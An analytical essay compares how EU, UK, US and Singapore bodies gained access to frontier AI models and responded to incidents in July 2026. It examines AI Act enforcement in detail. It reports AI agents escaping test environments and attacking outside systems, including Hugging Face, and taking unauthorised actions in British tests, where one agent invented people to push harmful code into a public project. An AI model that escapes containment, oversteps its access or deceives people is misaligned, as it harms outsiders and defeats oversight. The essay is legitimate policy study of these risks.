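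Other American bodies got access to Mythos Preview before CISA. The US centre was reportedly testing the model, and the NSA was using it, although the Defense Department, which oversees the NSA, had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Axios could not establish what the NSA was using it for. CISA is responsible for protecting civilian infrastructure, but its access was not reported as imminent until around June (Defense One, 2026).

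The British institute tested Mythos Preview by agreement and published its results on 13 April. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that the European Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic by 11 May and still had no access to the model. OpenAI had meanwhile offered the Commission its own hacking model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, without being pressed. When a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested Mythos, its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, avoided the question. IAPP quoted him as saying that the Commission would make sure it got access, "if needed", once the AI Office's powers began in August.

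Before that, Anthropic had invited the Commission to arrange access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, after a meeting in San Francisco on 29 May, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would join Project Glasswing. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reported that the two sides still had to agree on how ENISA would keep the model secure.

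The US government then cut off access to two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on national security grounds. The French AI and Digital Council dates the cutoff to 12 June, and ITPro describes it as a temporary export restriction that in effect banned foreign users. The government lifted the restriction after Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered it more early access.

ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. That was 156 days after Mythos Preview was announced, whereas the British institute had published six days after the announcement. ENISA got OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra faster, within about a week of its release on 3 September, but the British institute had tested that model before its release.

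Singapore's institute probably had no access to Mythos in the spring. *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos* (Dubois and Murgia, 2026) described Anthropic's June offer to the EU as the first outside the United States and Britain.

ENISA got access to Mythos through a programme that Anthropic controlled, and ENISA does not enforce the AI Act. The Next Web wrongly presents this access as an early example of Article 55 of the Act being applied. Article 55 lists providers' duties, while the power to examine a model is in Article 92. Nobody has reported that the AI Office itself has tested Mythos, or that the Commission has used Article 92 on any model.

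CEPS (2026) complained that ENISA had spent weeks petitioning a private American laboratory, and called for an AI Office that can evaluate models' hacking abilities in-house. That would help the Office test models, but it might not get the Office access to them. The Act's duties apply to a provider that places a model on the EU market, and in April Anthropic was supplying Mythos Preview to a closed group that may have had no European customers. Even if the AI Office had already had its powers, Anthropic could have argued that they did not apply. A developer that holds a model back because it is dangerous may therefore also keep it outside the Commission's powers, while an institute that tests models by voluntary agreement, like the British one, can still ask for access.

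### The July break-ins

According to the French site Boursorama, an autonomous agent based on two OpenAI models left a closed test environment in mid-July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that more than 700 agents took part.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. In September it reported in a further assessment that four of its models, including Mythos 5, had reached the open internet during wrongly configured tests. ITPro traced misconfigurations behind incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to one outside testing firm, Irregular.

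These incidents were accidents in tests meant to make models safe. A regulator would have had nothing to inspect if it looked only at finished products, and could miss a contractor shared by several developers if it looked only at the developers themselves.

### From briefings to formal questions

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the incidents before they told the public. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes a Commission official saying on 31 July that the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up more formally. The AI Office could not yet do so, because its powers began two days later.

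Mätzler dates the Office's first formal requests for information to 24 August, while Mondaq dates them to 29 August. The Office probably sent the requests on 24 August and the public heard of them on 29 August, since the 29th was a Saturday and Boursorama reports that Commissioner Henna Virkkunen posted about them on LinkedIn that weekend.

The first of two sets of requests covered how companies keep their models secure, use outside evaluators and monitor models after release. The second covered copyright and training data. On 9 October Virkkunen said the first set had gone to about 10 companies with the most advanced models and the second to about 20, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq says the copyright set alone went to more than 30 companies, but that figure was more likely the total, because the Commission had announced it for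 both sets together.

Virkkunen confirmed on the same day that OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies were among the recipients. The Commission had not named any of them before, according to the Swiss news agency AWP. The Office also sent the companies guidance on how an outside evaluation should work. The guidance was useful because a company can truthfully say it uses external experts even if their test was very superficial.

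Virkkunen overstated the law when she later told journalists that the Act obliges companies to use such experts. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models, including by attacking them, and a recital allows the testing to be internal or external. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets a stronger expectation that companies use external experts.

Also on 9 October, the Scientific Panel held a special meeting about loss of control, self-improving AI, and whether people can still monitor the newest models, according to the European Commission. The panel does not seem to have issued a qualified alert, which would have added little by then because the Office already knew about the incidents.

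The August questions were general and went both to companies that had reported accidents and to companies that had not. According to a Euronews report that Constantin summarised, the Office judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over to be insufficient. On Friday 6 November, 14 weeks after Anthropic's disclosure, it sent the two companies questions about the incidents themselves. Commissioner Virkkunen gave this date in an interview reported by ECO. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* dates the questions to October, but Virkkunen is the better source.

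The November questions covered how many incidents there had been and which had affected the EU. According to Uuk, they also covered how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices, as well as reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that the companies themselves were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing. If so, requests for information will not solve the problem, even with severe fines for bad answers, because a company cannot report what it has not noticed. The Office would have to examine how companies monitor their own tests, which requires technical staff.

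Some news reports in October said that the Commission had opened an investigation, but it had not formally done so. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies that month or in January, but a spokesperson said that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Nothing had changed two days later, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). If proceedings open in December, the Commission will have taken slightly longer to open them than it took to open its first case under the Digital Services Act, against X.

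### Simple requests and requests by decision

The title of the August requests includes the phrase "simple request", which is also used in EU competition law. There, a simple request is a letter that a company may decline to answer, but the Commission can fine it for answering with incorrect or misleading information. A request by decision is a formal legal act. The company must answer in full, can be fined if it does not, and can challenge the decision in court.

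The AI Act now uses both forms for AI systems that the Office supervises, such as a developer's own chatbot. An official who expects cooperation can start with the simple form and move to a decision if the company stalls.

The Office can only make binding requests about general-purpose models, so it should not title them "simple". A company that took the title to mean the request was voluntary, and ignored it, would at least have a good argument that it had not broken the law intentionally.

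### Does the Act cover a test before release?

Lawyers who doubt that the Act covers the July incidents can point to Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development of AI models before they go on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before release. Legislators had a good reason for these exclusions, because researchers would otherwise face paperwork for thousands of experimental models that nobody will sell.

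A Commission official gave journalists the opposing view, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The official said that the Commission does not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This makes sense as policy, since an attack does the same damage whether or not the attacking model is for sale, but it is hard to find in the text of the rules. A model is placed on the market when a company first supplies it there, and a company whose agent escapes has not supplied it to anyone.

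The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that a test is no longer a laboratory test once the agent reaches the live internet. However, the Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data, and OpenAI did not intend to try out its agents on Hugging Face.

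Bloomberg's sources mentioned a more promising argument, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. A recital adds that such risks can arise throughout a model's life. For the word "development" to have any meaning, the Act must cover some laboratory work.

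Defence lawyers would reply that Article 55 binds only providers of models with systemic risk, and that a company becomes the provider of a model by placing it on the market. On this reading, a company must answer for how it developed a model it sells, but not for a model it never releases.

That reading seems the most faithful to the text, and the Commission would still have a case in some circumstances. The Office needs to know when European customers first got each model involved in the incidents. If the model was already on sale during the test, the exemption does not apply. If the company released it afterwards, the Office can ask whether the risk assessment took the break-in into account and whether the company fixed the cause. Only a model that the company never released in the EU would be completely exempt.

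Some of the most capable models stay in that last group for months because developers use them internally first. A legislature that copies the Act could address this by exempting research from most duties while still requiring developers to contain their models and report any escape. Neither requirement would burden a university laboratory much if the law kept the Act's computing threshold.

Even if a court sided with the companies, the incidents would not be lawful. Under Article 2(8), exempt testing must still comply with other EU law, and member states' criminal laws against hacking also apply. But prosecutors normally have to prove intent, which is difficult when no human told the agent to attack.

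### London, Washington and Singapore

Britain's AI Security Institute encountered the problem in its own tests. It says its agents attacked outsiders between 25 and 28 July, when OpenAI's breach was already public. The agents had open internet access, so they did not have to break out.

The institute counted 19 unauthorised actions across 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3 per cent). The Mythos 5 figure is not a general rate of misbehaviour, because the runs were not independent. One agent left messages and accounts on a public website, and later agents found and used them. Some tasks were also set up incorrectly, so the agent believed it could not succeed by the permitted route.

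In the most serious case, an agent invented several people to persuade a volunteer to accept harmful code into a public software project. A human reviewer rejected the code. The institute stopped all the runs within an hour of its security alert, told the website and the people affected, and published a report in early August. It also planned a review by METR, an independent evaluator.

The report, which concerns the institute's own mistake, is more detailed than anything the Commission has published about the incidents. But the institute has no legal powers, so it could only change its own tests and work with the two companies on the investigation, and it did both.

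The US centre does not appear to have published anything about the July incidents, and it could not have compelled the companies. Other parts of the federal government could, as their intervention against Anthropic in June had shown. That intervention was much faster than anything in the AI Act, and according to ITPro it took Mythos 5 and Fable 5 away from every user. The government was concerned that somebody might get round the safeguards. Anthropic thought the weakness was narrow, and outsiders had little evidence to judge who was right.

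The suspension also did nothing about agents that attack without being told to. A month later, Mythos 5 invented people in the British tests. In the White House Accord of September, companies promised to monitor their models for unintended hacking. This deals with the danger more directly, but the accord is voluntary.

Virkkunen told ECO that several American states are investigating. California's law on advanced AI counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if the model causes death or injury. A break-in that only exposed data would normally not qualify unless the model had also deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe more likely. So the state law with the clearest duty to report may not have covered the year's best-known incidents.

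Singapore's institute does not seem to have published findings about the incidents either, and it had no power over the companies. The government's response was more general. In October it released the starter kit for testing agents, and Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed that countries share reports of AI failures. Both address the right problem, but neither would have given Singapore any information about what happened in July.

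| Body | Access to Mythos before July | Information after the incidents | Power to order a change | Findings published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | None reported; ENISA had an offer from June | Early briefings from both companies, then formal requests in August and November | Yes, from 2 August, but disputed for tests before release | None by early December |
| UK institute | Yes, from April | Its own test records, and cooperation with both companies | None | Evaluation of Mythos Preview in April; report on its own incident in August |
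| US centre | Yes, reportedly from April | Not public | None, though the federal government restricted two models in June | None on the incidents |
| Singapore's institute | None reported | Not public | None | None on the incidents |

### How far one summer's incidents can settle the argument

The table is only weak evidence that Britain did better before the incidents and the EU after them, because there was just one cluster of incidents, and one testing firm's mistakes may have caused several of them. A dangerous biology model or a faulty hospital system would have tested other parts of each arrangement, and the national authorities and sector regulators played almost no part in these events.

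The incidents also don't show whether legal powers prevent accidents, because the EU had no such powers over models in July. OpenAI and Anthropic knew that the powers were coming, which may be why they briefed the Commission early, but they also told the public, though no law clearly required it. Their openness makes every oversight body look better informed than it might be with a more secretive company. Nobody knows how many similar incidents other developers have kept quiet about or failed to notice.

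The British institute's April tests measured what Mythos Preview could do when told to attack. They did not show that a later Mythos model would deceive strangers without being told to, and the institute admits that it did not anticipate behaviour of that severity. This is some evidence that early access to a model does little to guard against such behaviour unless testers also look for what the model does unprompted, in an environment that it can't leave.

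For the EU, the evidence so far covers only the first step of enforcement. The Office sent binding questions within a month of getting its powers, and both companies replied. Neither the questions nor the answers are public, so it is unknown whether the Office learned more from them than the British did by asking. By 6 December, no fine, order or compulsory evaluation had been reported. If the Commission opens proceedings, it will have to say which duties it suspects the companies of breaking, and that will be the first official indication of how far it thinks the Act applies inside the laboratory.
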